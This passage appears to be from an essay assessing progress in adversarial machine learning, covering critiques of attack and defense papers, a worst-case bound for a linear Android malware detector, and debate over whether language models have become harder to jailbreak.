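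Publication counts can't show that he is wrong. While Carlini's list grew by about 12,700 papers, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 60% to 74%. Most of those papers weren't aimed at raising that accuracy, so dividing one figure by the other would be wrong. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues started with just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples and identified 1,652 as possible defense papers. The rest included new attacks, applications and theory.

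Biggio thinks many attack papers add little. He complained of "too many new attack papers", each claiming to outperform all the others. He and his colleagues tested more than 100 implementations of attacks in about 1,000 configurations to find out which worked best. This comparison would have been unnecessary if the original papers had tested their attacks under the same conditions.

Adversarial training and certified defenses have held up, and researchers know more about testing than they did in 2015. Progress is clearest where the attacker has few options, as with Biggio's firewall for SQL injection and a detector of malicious Android apps that he and his colleagues tested on 5,600 malicious and 121,000 harmless apps.

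The Android detector is linear, and each of its features records whether an app contains something such as a particular permission. If an attacker may change k features, the score can fall by at most

k × max|wᵢ|,

where max|wᵢ| is the largest weight, ignoring signs. The defender therefore trains the detector with a penalty on its largest weight, which spreads the evidence over more features. Suppose a malicious app scores 3 points above the threshold and no weight is larger than 0.5. The attacker then has to change at least six features, whatever method she uses. The same idea lay behind the early spam filters with more even weights, but here the penalty follows from a calculation of the worst case.

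Biggio concludes from such cases that making a model secure by itself is difficult, but can help when the inputs have few dimensions and the attacker is constrained. Photographs have many dimensions, and someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot may type anything, so success with malware and firewalls doesn't imply success with photographs or chatbots. The evidence also comes mainly from his own group.

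*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) reports that influential members of the field had begun to question whether more attacks and defenses were worth publishing, since the attacks rarely worked on real systems and the defenses gave limited protection. It proposes using the same methods for socially useful purposes. Waseda's August list includes such work, for example slightly changing a photograph so that software can't swap the face in it. These papers may be valuable, but they add to the count without making any classifier harder to attack.

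Rando and colleagues consider several more optimistic views. One is that slower progress is to be expected because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average performance, but they think worst-case performance has barely improved.

A company may still benefit from a model that resists 99% of attacks instead of 90%, especially if the company blocks users after a few failures. If each attempt is independent, an attacker needs an average of 100 attempts to succeed against the better model and 10 against the other. Whether that counts as progress depends on the threat model, because the difference matters a great deal for a service that can watch its users and much less for a model that attackers can download and test in private.

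Rando and colleagues suggest that every paper state whether it studies a real security problem or tries to improve scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. For a real system, showing that an attack causes serious harm can be useful even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. Publication counts that combine both kinds of paper can't measure progress on either.
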